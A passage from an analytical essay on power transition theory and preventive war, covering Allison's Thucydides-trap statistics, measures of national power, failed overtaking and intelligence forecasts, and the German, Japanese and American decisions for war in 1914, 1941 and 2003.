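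The share of cases that ended in war depends on how one repairs the list:

| Cases counted | Cases | Wars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's original list | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Without Germany's recent rise in Europe | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Also without the Franco-Prussian, Russo-Japanese and 1914 cases | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Original list plus 14 candidate cases | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| Only cases since the mid-twentieth century | 7 | 1 | 14% |

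Defense One (2018) objects that the recent German case is not a real transition, because all three countries relied on the United States for their security. The objection is fair, but the case was peaceful, so dropping it raises the share of cases that ended in war. The third row also drops three wars to which Chan's and Levy's criticisms apply, and the share returns to 75 per cent. Leaving out doubtful cases therefore does little to weaken Allison's figure.

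Adding cases changes the result more. Hanania found 14 further cases that the project was considering, and only seven of them had ended in war. We would expect this if the original list overrepresented famous rivalries, since a change of rank that ended in a great war is easier to remember than one that passed quietly.

The original cases also overlap. The Second World War appears twice, once for Germany and once for Japan. If those count as one case, the record becomes 11 wars in 15 cases. A fair coin tossed 15 times would land heads at least 11 times almost 6 per cent of the time, so the result would miss the usual 5 per cent standard of statistical significance.

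Several of Allison's cases also date from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when, by Lebow's count, the great powers were at war 95 per cent of the time. That share fell to 71 per cent in the eighteenth century and 29 per cent from 1815 to 1914. In the earliest period, almost any two great powers that stayed rivals for long could expect to fight, whether or not one was overtaking the other. Nuclear weapons have since made war between great powers far more dangerous for both sides. Hanania also mentions satellite imagery, which makes it harder for states to misjudge each other's strength. Only one of the seven recent cases ended in war, which fits the idea that the danger has fallen, but seven cases are too few to prove it. That result is statistically consistent with a true rate of war anywhere from below 1 per cent to nearly 60 per cent.

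Allison has replied to criticism of this kind in an appendix to *Destined for War*, which Hanania quotes. He agrees that his set of cases is too small to support claims about laws, and says his purpose was "to explore a phenomenon". But Hanania points out that Allison had also written in *The Atlantic* that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not". That sentence uses the cases as a base rate, so how he chose them matters a great deal. His reply would be a good defence if he had used them only to show how fear and pride can push states towards war.

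### Why most wars can follow shifts while most shifts stay peaceful

Even a complete list of great wars would not provide the base rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that history contained 100 large shifts in power between rivals and 400 comparable periods without one:

| | Major war | No major war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| No large shift | 2 | 398 | 400 |

A government watching a rival rise needs to know how often a large shift is followed by war. That figure, in the top row, is 8 per cent. It is 16 times the rate in the quiet periods, but 92 in every 100 shifts still pass without a war. A historian who starts with the ten wars will get a different figure, 80 per cent, because eight of them followed a large shift.

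With the values used earlier, a probability of 8 per cent would not justify the strike (threshold 60 per cent) or even the export ban (threshold 25 per cent). To justify either, the government would need to know something about this rival that set it apart from most others.

The same table shows how choosing cases by their outcome can exaggerate the danger. A researcher who collects well-known cases will probably find all eight shifts that led to war but perhaps only three of the 92 peaceful ones, such as a famous reconciliation. Wars would then make up eight of the 11 cases, or 73 per cent. This can happen without any dishonesty, because historians write more about wars than about peaceful adjustments.

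In a related criticism, Hanania points out that Allison chose states that were already threatening each other's position and then counted how many fought. If China had risen as Japan did after 1945, without becoming more assertive militarily, it would not have qualified for the list. Rivalry depends partly on what both governments decide to do, so the share of rivals that fought is a poor guide to what happens when a country's economy simply grows.

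Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, survey many recent studies and report that the vast majority of great-power transitions since 1500 included a direct clash between great powers. The studies are not independent confirmations, because they all draw on the same five centuries. In some cases, the war may also have caused the transition.

The strongest states have changed places too rarely for anyone to fill in the table with real numbers for them. Rhamey says that defenders of the theory have long recognised this and responded by also studying weaker states, including those that compete for first place within their own regions. This gives them many more cases, but it requires them to assume that regional rivals behave like global ones, which Levy doubts. He notes that great powers have usually joined forces against a state that threatened to dominate Europe,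 but rarely against the leading naval and commercial power. He thinks different kinds of shift probably carry different risks of war.

### The defence from dissatisfaction

The theory's defenders think many of these criticisms are misdirected. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, Rhamey says that near-equality and dissatisfaction each make war more likely but never certain, so peaceful transitions do not refute the theory. Levy accepts this defence for the case of the United States, which overtook Britain peacefully, and thinks Chan was wrong to count that case against the theory.

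Chan gives two cases that are harder to reconcile with the claim. In 1941 Germany invaded a weaker Soviet Union, and Japan attacked a much stronger United States. He concludes that the balance of power between two states does not seem to decide whether they fight. He also argues that a power transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Levy agrees, but adds that a transition could still raise the risk considerably.

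Rhamey also draws on *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (DiCicco and Levy 1999), an assessment of the whole research programme that separates the theory's core from questions further research could settle. He argues that Chan's complaints about timing and measurement leave the core intact, because the core is only that near-equality makes war more likely. But Levy cites the same assessment for another weakness, the theory's lack of any account of bargaining. Without one, the theory cannot explain why two states would fight when both could gain from a settlement.

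What counts as a transition can also vary from writer to writer. Lemke (1997), in *The Continuation of History*, argues that the theory has a long record of empirical support and is consistent with both the absence of great-power war since 1945 and the peaceful end of the Cold War. The Soviet economy never reached 80 per cent of the American one, so by the usual definition the two were never at parity, and the theory would predict peace. Allison, however, lists the Cold War among his four transitions that avoided war, which treats the same 40 years as a narrow escape.

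Adding dissatisfaction makes the theory more plausible but harder to use, because a government must judge whether its rival is dissatisfied without the evidence a war would provide. Levy says researchers have rarely included dissatisfaction in their tests. He sees more promise in a recent measure by Susan Sample than in earlier measures, but he warns against equating dissatisfaction with a plan to overturn the existing order. A state may resent that order and still decide that challenging it by force is too risky.

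China tests whether experts can judge in advance if a state is satisfied with the existing order. Chan argues that China has mostly accepted that order, and that the United States has done more to upset it, by leaving arms-control treaties and voting against large majorities at the United Nations. Ja Ian Chong answers that a state can join international organisations in order to change their agendas or block their decisions. Tadeusz Kugler points to China's growing navy and nuclear arsenal, its overseas bases and its seizures in the South China Sea. The three were writing at about the same time, and they could not agree on which of the theory's categories China belonged in.

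A rising state may also hide its dissatisfaction. Duan notes in *Power transition in process* that it may accommodate a stronger state to avoid early hostility, which makes a future challenger hard to identify. But a government that treats good behaviour as a disguise cannot discover that it is wrong, because whatever the rival does will seem to confirm the threat.

Stacie Goddard's *When Right Makes Might*, also discussed in *Beyond Theoretical Determinism*, argues that declining powers have made this judgement by listening to how the rising state justified itself. President James Monroe spoke of law, free trade and non-interference, and Britain tolerated the American occupation of Florida. Bismarck appealed to international agreements when Prussia occupied Schleswig-Holstein in 1864, and the other great powers accepted the occupation. Both men used more expansionist language at home. The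 reviewer suspects that foreign governments believed the moderate version partly because it suited them, since Britain in Monroe's time was dealing with a recession and widespread protests. The United States later overtook Britain without fighting it again, while Prussia was at war with France six years after occupying Schleswig-Holstein.

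## Checking the forecast of who will be stronger, and when

The first difficulty in checking Forecast 1, that the rival will overtake, is deciding what to count, even though anyone can look up a country's output. Depending on the measure, China passed the United States in the 1980s, the mid-1990s or the 2010s, or has yet to do so.

### Measuring national power

Researchers who study war mostly use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) to measure national power. A country's score is the average of its shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives scores for 1816 to 2022, so a researcher can put Bismarck's Prussia and modern China on the same scale.

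Steel now distorts the index. In 2022 China made about 54 per cent of the world's steel and the United States about 4 per cent. Each component counts for a sixth of the score, so steel alone puts China about eight points ahead on a scale where all countries' scores add up to 100. The United States accounted for roughly 39 per cent of the world's military spending and China for 13 per cent, but that lead offsets only about four of those points. The index has no component for computer chips, satellites or nuclear warheads.

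Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, is simpler, but economists compare it across countries in two ways. They can convert yuan into dollars at the market exchange rate, or they can adjust for lower prices in China, which gives GDP at purchasing power parity. The adjusted figure is a better guide to how many soldiers and shipyard workers a government can pay at home. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund estimated that China had just passed the United States on that measure. In 2020 the World Bank published new price comparisons that showed the two economies almost level in 2017, which made the estimated date of China's overtaking about three years later.

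The political scientist Michael Beckley objects that CINC and GDP both count what a country has without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and protect its own people. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he proposed measuring net resources instead, using GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a rough approximation. He reported that this predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than either CINC or GDP. At a given GDP, a larger population lowers a country's score on Beckley's measure but raises it on CINC and in Lebow's ranking, which multiplied GDP by population.

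Beckley's stand-in for power is GDP squared divided by population. China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States, so its economy would have to be about twice as large to match the American score. In 2024 it was about 1.3 times as large at purchasing power parity, which gives China 41 per cent of the American score. If China's economy grew two percentage points a year faster than America's and both populations stayed the same, the scores would be equal around 2046.

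| Measure | When China passed the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP × population (Lebow) | 1980s |
| CINC | Mid-1990s |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | 2014, or about 2017 on revised prices |
| GDP at market exchange rates | Not by 2024, when it had 64% of the American figure |
| GDP × GDP per head (Beckley) | Not by 2024, when it had 41% of the American figure |

An American government that treated overtaking as its deadline for preventive action would now be some 30 years late by one of these measures and 20 years early by another. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter on conflict research, treats the choice of measure as less important because the usual measures correlate strongly with one another. They do across all the world's countries, since every measure ranks the United States above Laos. But the correlation is much less help in comparing two countries of similar power,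 which is the comparison that matters for forecasts of overtaking.

Another way to judge a measure is to see how well it predicts who wins. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) tested the capability ratio, which compares two states' CINC scores, on the outcomes of militarised disputes. The baseline is a null model that gives every dispute the same odds, based on how often past disputes ended each way. The capability ratio was "barely better than random guessing".

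They then built a better measure from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which estimates how likely one state is to beat the other. They used a combination of machine-learning models to estimate how each of the six components affected the odds, rather than averaging them. The score predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio. Because the ratio improved predictions very little, the new score's improvement may still be modest. But the result shows that the six components contain useful information and that averaging them loses most of it.

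*Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* describes redoing 18 other studies that had used the old measure as a control. The new score usually fitted the data better. The paper also reworks an analysis of when conflict begins, and finds it most likely when the state that benefits least from existing arrangements has a preponderance of power. This is closer to Organski's dissatisfied challenger than to a simple change of rank, so a correct forecast of one state overtaking another would still leave much of the danger unexplained.

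*The Balance of Power and War* gives another reason for caution. In a simple test on pairs of states from 1816 to 2014, the stronger state seemed more likely to start a confrontation, which favours the theory that a balance of power keeps the peace. In a version that left out who started the confrontation, unequal pairs seemed less likely to have one, which favours power transition theory. But in both versions, relative power made a negligible difference to the chance of conflict.

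These measures don't work for a rival that is about to cross a military threshold. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, when its economy was tiny by all of them.

### Dates for economic overtaking

In the 1961 edition of his widely used economics textbook, Paul Samuelson suggested that Soviet output might pass America's as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. In the 1980 edition the dates were 2002 and 2012, so the earlier date was still more than 20 years away. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and its output had never come close to America's.

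Herman Kahn, an American strategist, suggested in *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970) that Japan might match American output by about 2000. In 1995 a strong yen lifted Japan's GDP to roughly 70 per cent of America's at market exchange rates, short of the 80 per cent that Organski's followers count as parity. The figure had fallen below half by 2000 and to about 14 per cent by 2024.

Forecasts for China have moved in both directions. The forecasts below are for GDP at market exchange rates and come from the bank Goldman Sachs, *The Economist*, the London consultancy Cebr and Bloomberg's research arm.

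| Forecaster | Published | China passes the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2003 | About 2040 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2009 | 2027 |
| *The Economist* | 2010 | 2019 |
| Cebr | 2020 | 2028 |
| Cebr | 2022 | 2036 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2022 | About 2035 |
| Bloomberg | 2023 | Mid-2040s, narrowly and not for long |

Cebr postponed its date by eight years in only two years. *The Economist*'s date is the only one that has passed, and the magazine published its assumptions, so we can see what went wrong. It assumed that China would grow by 7.75 per cent a year and America by 2.5 per cent, that inflation would be 4 per cent in China and 1.5 per cent in America, and that the yuan would rise by 3 per cent a year against the dollar. Together, these assumptions raise China's GDP relative to America's by about 11 per cent a year, enough to take it from 40 per cent of America's in 2010 to parity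 in 2019.

China's real growth averaged about 7.3 per cent, close to what the magazine had assumed. But Chinese prices rose more slowly than assumed, and the yuan ended the period slightly lower than it began. In 2019 China's GDP was about two-thirds of America's. Most of the error came from the exchange rate, which has little to do with how many ships or missiles China can build.

An error of one percentage point in the forecast growth gap can also move a supposed deadline this far off by a decade or two. China's GDP was 64 per cent of US GDP in 2024. If exchange rates moved only to offset inflation, China would overtake the United States around 2039 if it grew three points a year faster, around 2047 if it grew two points faster, and around 2069 if it grew one point faster.

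### The bomber and missile gaps

Military forecasts usually cover only a few years, but secrecy makes even a rival's current strength uncertain. In 1956 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but the Soviets ended up with fewer than 200.

The missile forecasts were worse. In February 1960 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of American intelligence agencies, predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. By September 1961 the Americans had satellite photographs, and a new estimate cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, fewer than the United States had.

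British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and estimated the long-range missiles more accurately, but they did poorly on the Soviet Union's medium-range ones. The two countries' analysts started from different assumptions, and neither set of assumptions was reliable for every kind of missile.

Wohlstetter (1974), an American strategist who disputed the idea of a runaway arms race, argued that American forecasts in the 1960s had repeatedly underestimated the Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union drew level in intercontinental missiles around the end of that decade. Discounting every warning would not have corrected these forecasts, because an official who had learned to do so from the exaggerated missile gap would have underestimated the Soviet force even more.

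### Estimates of foreign nuclear programmes

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Sixty years later there were nine. Yusuf's *Nuclear Futures* surveys six decades of such predictions by intelligence agencies and scholars so that later forecasters can see where and why the predictions went wrong.

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006) examines how well the United States judged the nuclear weapons programmes of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build such weapons. They found that American intelligence had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly for reasons connected with policy. Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, *Weapons grade*, reports that nine of the 16 were overestimated, including those of Libya,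 North Korea and Iran.

Even years later, scholars can misjudge which intelligence estimates were too high. Montgomery gave North Korea as his example of policy distorting intelligence. He told Koch that American warnings about a uranium-enrichment programme there had grown more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s, and that the claim now looked dubious. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. The programme was real, though the earlier warnings may still have exaggerated how far the work had got.

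Several bombs also arrived earlier than expected. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American intelligence thought 1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the achievement. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. According to a review of Vince Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies* in War on the Rocks, American intelligence had correctly judged Germany to be well behind five years earlier.

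In August 1964, American analysts could see from overhead photographs that China would have a test site ready within about two months. But according to the Jewish Policy Center, they expected China to use plutonium from a small reactor, so they thought it would not have enough bomb material until mid-1965. China tested a uranium bomb that October.

British intelligence made errors in both directions over India's nuclear programme. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German estimates, finds that in 1965 the British overstated how quickly India could build a weapon. In 1969 they said that India was unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years. They also promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, though they allowed that India could prepare a demonstration in secret. Ministers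 did not get the promised warning before India exploded a device in May 1974. An earlier British report from 1969 had predicted no nuclear capability for five years, which was literally correct because the test came five years and four months later, but it still left ministers unprepared.

Alex Bollfrass, in Good Authority, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Montgomery and Mount. He compared American, British and German intelligence during the Cold War and calculated that British and American estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, he says, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

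Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. If an agency issues 20 correct estimates about a country's programme and one inflated one, a scholar who scores every estimate finds 95 per cent accuracy, while a scholar who gives all the estimates a single mark may record an overestimate. This difference in counting can explain why one study finds more errors than the other, but not why the errors run in opposite directions, which remains unresolved. Neither study alone is a good enough reason to adjust an agency's warning up or down.

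*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* finds that the agencies habitually inflated the danger only when they expected an arms race. A government considering preventive action usually believes it is in such a race, so that is when it is most likely to receive inflated estimates.

### Why the errors recur

Forecasters often extend recent growth in a straight line. People start asking when a country will overtake its rival once it has grown unusually fast, but such growth seldom lasts. Samuelson and Kahn each wrote when the challenger they had chosen was doing exceptionally well. Military forecasters make a similar mistake when they see a factory and assume it will soon run at full capacity.

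Worst-case planning adds to the error. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of its Soviet analysis, explains that analysts leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster and an overestimate only some unnecessary insurance. In 1950 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs, when it had no stockpile ready to use. The history also says that analysts almost never considered that Soviet programmes might partly be reactions to what others did. If a rival builds more weapons because it sees its opponent arming against an imaginary force, the overestimate does more harm than buying unnecessary insurance.

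This habit is especially harmful in the threshold calculation, because the government has already included the size of the disaster in L. In the earlier example, a 70 per cent chance of overtaking and a 50 per cent chance of attack gave a threat of 35 per cent, well below the 60 per cent required for a strike. Suppose that analysts, to be prudent, report 85 and 75 per cent instead. The threat rises to 64 per cent and the strike appears justified, even though the analysts have no new information about the rival.

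An institution's interests can also bias its estimates. In June 1961 the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, believed the Soviet Union had about 120 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The army and navy, which competed with the air force for money, thought there were only a few. Political leaders can also bias estimates without asking for it. During the Cold War, more hawkish presidents tended to receive estimates of the Soviet arsenal that were higher relative to what later evidence showed, perhaps because agreeing with the president helped analysts' careers.

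Some errors arise because a rival succeeds in hiding things, and inspections help with this. Bollfrass found that stricter international inspections tended to go with more accurate estimates, even where inspectors checked only the declared sites. However, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* reports that more information about a government's intentions did not in itself improve accuracy. In the earlier example, waiting a year was worthwhile only if the new evidence would be right at least about 88 per cent of the time. Bollfrass's scores put the British and American record above that threshold and the continental European record below it. But these averages include easy cases, so they may overstate how accurate an agency will be on a hard one.

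Leading states can also fail to see a challenger at all. Duan argues that this is partly because a rising state may behave well early on. A dominant state may also fall for what he calls the "fallacy of dominance", and so fail to offer weaker states enough incentives or to make its leadership acceptable to them. And a third country can make the future challenger look less hostile, or even useful, as when the United States cultivated China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s.

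For a government that prefers to wait, predicting a power shift too late is more dangerous than predicting it too early. If American leaders had decided in 1946 to put off any choice about the Soviet bomb until 1950, because they thought it unlikely before 1953, they would have been too late to prevent it, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### What a forecast has to state

A forecast needs a stated measure to support a decision about preventive action, because "stronger" or "ahead in AI" can mean several things, and an advocate can switch between them as the evidence changes. The measure should also fit the feared harm. If the fear is a blockade, the relevant figure is the number of ships and missiles near the island, not GDP at market exchange rates.

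A forecast that a rival will become stronger needs a date, or preferably several dates with a probability for each. A 10 per cent chance that the rival will overtake within three years and a 60 per cent chance within 15 would lead to a different policy from a 60 per cent chance within three, though an advocate could describe the rival in either case as "on course to overtake us".

The forecast should give probabilities as numbers, because a minister who hears that an attack is "likely" can't tell whether the probability exceeds a threshold of 60 per cent. Friedman, Baker and colleagues studied 888,328 geopolitical forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They found that the forecasts consistently became less accurate when they replaced the numbers with the broader categories that common verbal expressions imply, including some that intelligence analysts are told to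 use.

Finally, the forecaster should show how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out, because a single result proves little. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of victory at 70 per cent and then loses. He may have judged badly or had bad luck. To find out which, one has to check whether generals won about 70 per cent of all the battles in which they put the chance of victory at 70 per cent.

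An old CIA essay describes an attempt to score the agency's estimates in this way and calls it impossible. Nearly 20 years of National Intelligence Estimates contained at least 25,000 separate judgements, many hedged or minor. But a government can score only the forecasts most like the one it is considering. Scholars have since scored one such group, American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966, and found that nearly 80 per cent of those they could test were correct. Most of the errors came from the late 1950s, so the analysts seem to have learned from their mistakes.

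An agency's forecasting record can change the decision. Suppose an agency says that a rival will probably overtake within ten years, and by "probably" means 80 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival would then attack, the chance of both is 40 per cent, which is above the 25 per cent threshold for the export ban in the earlier example. But suppose the agency has issued 20 such warnings before and only eight came true. If the government therefore puts the chance of overtaking at 40 per cent, the chance of both falls to 20 per cent, and even the export ban is no longer justified.

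## Wars started because leaders thought time was against them

A government can forecast its decline correctly and still end up worse off for having gone to war over it. Judging a preventive war therefore requires asking both whether the leaders' forecast was right and whether fighting left their country better off than waiting would have.

### Germany in 1914

In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II discussed a possible European war with his military chiefs. Helmuth von Moltke, who planned Germany's campaigns as head of the General Staff, called war inevitable and added "the sooner, the better". The record in German History in Documents and Images shows that the navy wanted to put off a major war for a year and a half. Moltke objected that the army's position would get worse in the meantime.

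Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, feared the Russian army. Russia had lost a war to Japan and gone through a revolution in 1905, but it was now rearming fast and was due to complete its latest army programme in about 1917. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, the General Staff calculated that by then at the latest Germany would have no prospect of winning. The German war plan relied on defeating France in about forty days and then turning east, but from about 1910 German intelligence could see that Russia was learning to mobilise too quickly for that. In May 1914, according to Mental Floss, Moltke told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that "there was no alternative to waging a preventive war" while Germany could still hope to win it.

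Germany had good evidence that Russia's military was growing. But the General Staff, which was also campaigning for a bigger army, treated Germany's relative decline as beyond Germany's control. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg cites Niall Ferguson's finding that Germany was spending only 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence and could have afforded more. Stephen Schuker adds that two businessmen, Max Warburg and Albert Ballin, told the Kaiser that Germany was gaining on its rivals every year and could safely wait. They were judging by the economy, while Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, was judging by the army. Schuker thinks later economic statistics support the businessmen.

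The evidence that Russia would use its new strength against Germany was much weaker. Jagow admitted in a letter of 18 July 1914 that the Russian government was peace-loving and halfway friendly, but he expected that to change in a few years. He wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shrink from one if the chance came. His ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, replied that the General Staff had talked of such a war since Bismarck's day, and that Russia had no motive for attacking. Schuker calls the German fear a paranoid fantasy, but Robert Jervis, who introduces the essays, thinks it was not unreasonable.

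Moltke had little confidence in his own plan. He had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting, and some General Staff studies found that the army could not encircle and destroy the French as the plan required. He wanted war because he thought Germany's chances would be worse later, but that did not mean they were good enough in 1914.

After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Germany urged Austria-Hungary to take a hard line with Serbia. Russia supported Serbia, and on 1 August Germany declared war on Russia.

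Historians still disagree about how far fear of Russia explains Germany's decisions in 1914. Copeland, in the collection by Jervis and colleagues, argues that Germany alone preferred a general war to continued peace. He points out that Berlin had restrained Austria-Hungary in 1912–13 but pushed it forward in 1914, then declared war while a settlement was still possible. Trachtenberg agrees that preventive thinking affected German policy, but stresses that the generals were also reacting to military preparations Russia had begun in secret. He finds similar thinking in France, where a senior general wrote on 30 July that there would never be a better strategic occasion. Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte reject the preventive explanation. Otte holds that Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg wanted to keep the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia local.

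Bethmann's own testimony counts against Otte. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 1969) reports that in February 1918 Bethmann said "in a certain sense it was a preventive war" and recalled the military's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would no longer be able to in two years. He was out of office by then and had reason to blame the generals, but he was also undercutting Germany's official claim that it had simply defended itself.

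A closing window alone did not make Germany attack. Moltke's uncle, an earlier chief of the General Staff, asked for preventive war in 1875 and 1887, and Bismarck turned him down. Alfred von Schlieffen also asked for one in 1905, when defeat and revolution had left Russia almost helpless. According to 1914-1918-online, his request probably led to his dismissal. Germany thus passed up a much better opportunity in 1905 than the one it took in 1914. Waiting did not ruin the country, which had the world's second-largest economy by 1914.

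The attack on France failed at the Marne within six weeks, and the long war that Moltke had dreaded followed. Nobody can check his forecast for 1917, because the war itself helped to bring Russia down that year. Germany defeated Russia, the rival it had feared most, and imposed a harsh peace on it, but still lost the war, some two million soldiers, its monarchy and about an eighth of its territory. Trachtenberg thinks Britain would probably have stayed out if Germany had left France and Belgium alone, but in 1913 Moltke had dropped the only plan for attacking Russia first. The generals kept to the western plan although they knew it might bring Britain into the war against Germany. The General Staff began including Britain in its planning in 1905, according to 1914-1918-online, and Mental Floss quotes Moltke predicting in May 1914 that Britain would never promise to stand aside.

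### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders had better evidence that time was against them. According to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*, the United States supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil imports and cut off that supply in the summer of 1941. CIMSEC puts Japan's oil consumption that year at over 32 million barrels, up from about 21 million in 1931. The government expected its fuel oil to run out in two years.

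The naval forecast was just as bleak. Japanese planners believed Japan needed about 70 per cent of America's naval strength to defend the western Pacific, and in late 1941 it had roughly that. But Congress had voted for a huge shipbuilding programme in 1940, and the planners expected the ratio to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. In September 1941 the head of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly weaken without an operation but might be saved by a dangerous one.

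Japan's leaders were right that their position would weaken, and if anything they underestimated how much, since American shipyards built more than anyone in Tokyo had expected. But they were badly wrong to think war would help. Jeffrey Record notes in a study of the decision that America had ten times Japan's industrial base and a homeland that Japan could not attack. Japan's planners had no way to defeat it. They hoped to seize South-East Asia quickly, defend it, and wait for the Americans to tire of the war, preferably after Germany had won in Europe.

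Japan's planners also assumed that they had to fight the United States to take the oil they wanted in the Dutch East Indies. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* explains that they were sure the Americans would resist, so they decided to cripple the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect their flank. Roosevelt might well have gone to war over the colonies, but without the attack he would have had to persuade Congress to fight for Dutch and British possessions.

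American officials had seen the danger of an oil embargo. A U.S. State Department paper records that the armed forces had advised against provoking trouble in the Far East because they were not ready to fight in two oceans, and that gaining time became a top priority. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets, and oil exports stopped. According to The Globalist, State Department official Dean Acheson turned the freeze into a full trade embargo, and Roosevelt let it stand, apparently because he was afraid of looking like an appeaser.

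Japan had faced a gradual decline, but the embargo gave it a deadline. In Fearon's terms, the embargo increased the drop in strength that Japan could expect if it stayed at peace. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from China and Indochina, which its leaders found unacceptable. Record calls Japan a "serial aggressor state", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, but he also blames the United States for grievously miscalculating that sanctions and a show of force would deter it. Anyone planning to cut off a rival's supplies, whether of oil or of advanced chips, therefore needs to estimate how long the rival can last without them.

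Japan took the oilfields, but American submarines later sank many of the tankers bringing the oil home. The Japanese navy lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in June 1942, and by 1945 Japan had lost its whole empire and some three million people. The American terms would have required it to give up China and Indochina, both of which it lost in the war.

Even a short delay might have changed Japan's decision to attack. The Soviet army began its counter-offensive outside Moscow on 5 December 1941, two days before Pearl Harbor. If Japan's leaders had waited a few months, they would have used up some of their oil, but they would have known that the German victory they were counting on was in doubt.

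### Iraq in 2003

The United States went to war with Iraq in 2003 over a threat that turned out not to exist. A National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. Much of the evidence for that programme was aluminium tubes that Energy Department experts thought were for rockets, and much of the evidence for biological weapons came from an Iraqi defector who had made his story up.

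UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed months, not years, to settle the remaining questions. The invasion began on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group, which the Americans set up to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant chemical or biological stocks. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended, and had left his capabilities in doubt partly to deter Iran.

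The war did remove any chance of that, but it also killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. It cost the United States more than $800 billion, compared with the $50–60 billion the White House budget director had suggested. Iran, which had a real nuclear programme, gained influence in Baghdad.

### Why a state might attack a programme that does not exist

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that even a rational government, free of incompetence or self-deception, could have made the mistake that led to the Iraq war. Fearon's model takes the rising state's growth as given, whereas in this one a rival chooses whether to arm. Because new weapons take time to have an effect, the rival's opponent has a chance to attack first, but it may not be able to see whether the rival is arming.

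A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. Intelligence detects a real programme with probability s and never reports one that does not exist. The rival loses 10 by arming, gains 50 if its programme survives, and loses 50 if it is attacked, whether or not it is arming. For the government, L is still 100 and C is still 30, but e is 1 because the war it is considering would remove the whole threat. The government always attacks a programme it detects.

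If the government never attacked without evidence, arming would be worth 50(1 − s) − 50s − 10, or 40 − 100s, to the rival. This is negative when s is above 0.4, so the rival does not arm and the government has no reason to attack. Imperfect intelligence can therefore keep the peace if it is good enough that the rival expects arming to leave it worse off.

When s is below 0.4, the rival would like to arm in secret. But if it always armed, the government would always attack, and arming would be pointless. If it never armed, the government would stop attacking without evidence, and the rival would again benefit from arming. In the only stable outcome, neither side is predictable. The rival arms just often enough that, when intelligence finds nothing, the chance of a hidden programme equals the government's threshold probability, C/(eL), or 30 per cent. The government attacks just often enough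 to make arming no better for the rival than staying disarmed.

| Chance of detecting a real programme | Chance that the rival arms | Chance of attack when nothing is detected | Chance of a mistaken war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 80% | 56% |
| 20% | 35% | 67% | 43% |
| 30% | 38% | 50% | 31% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

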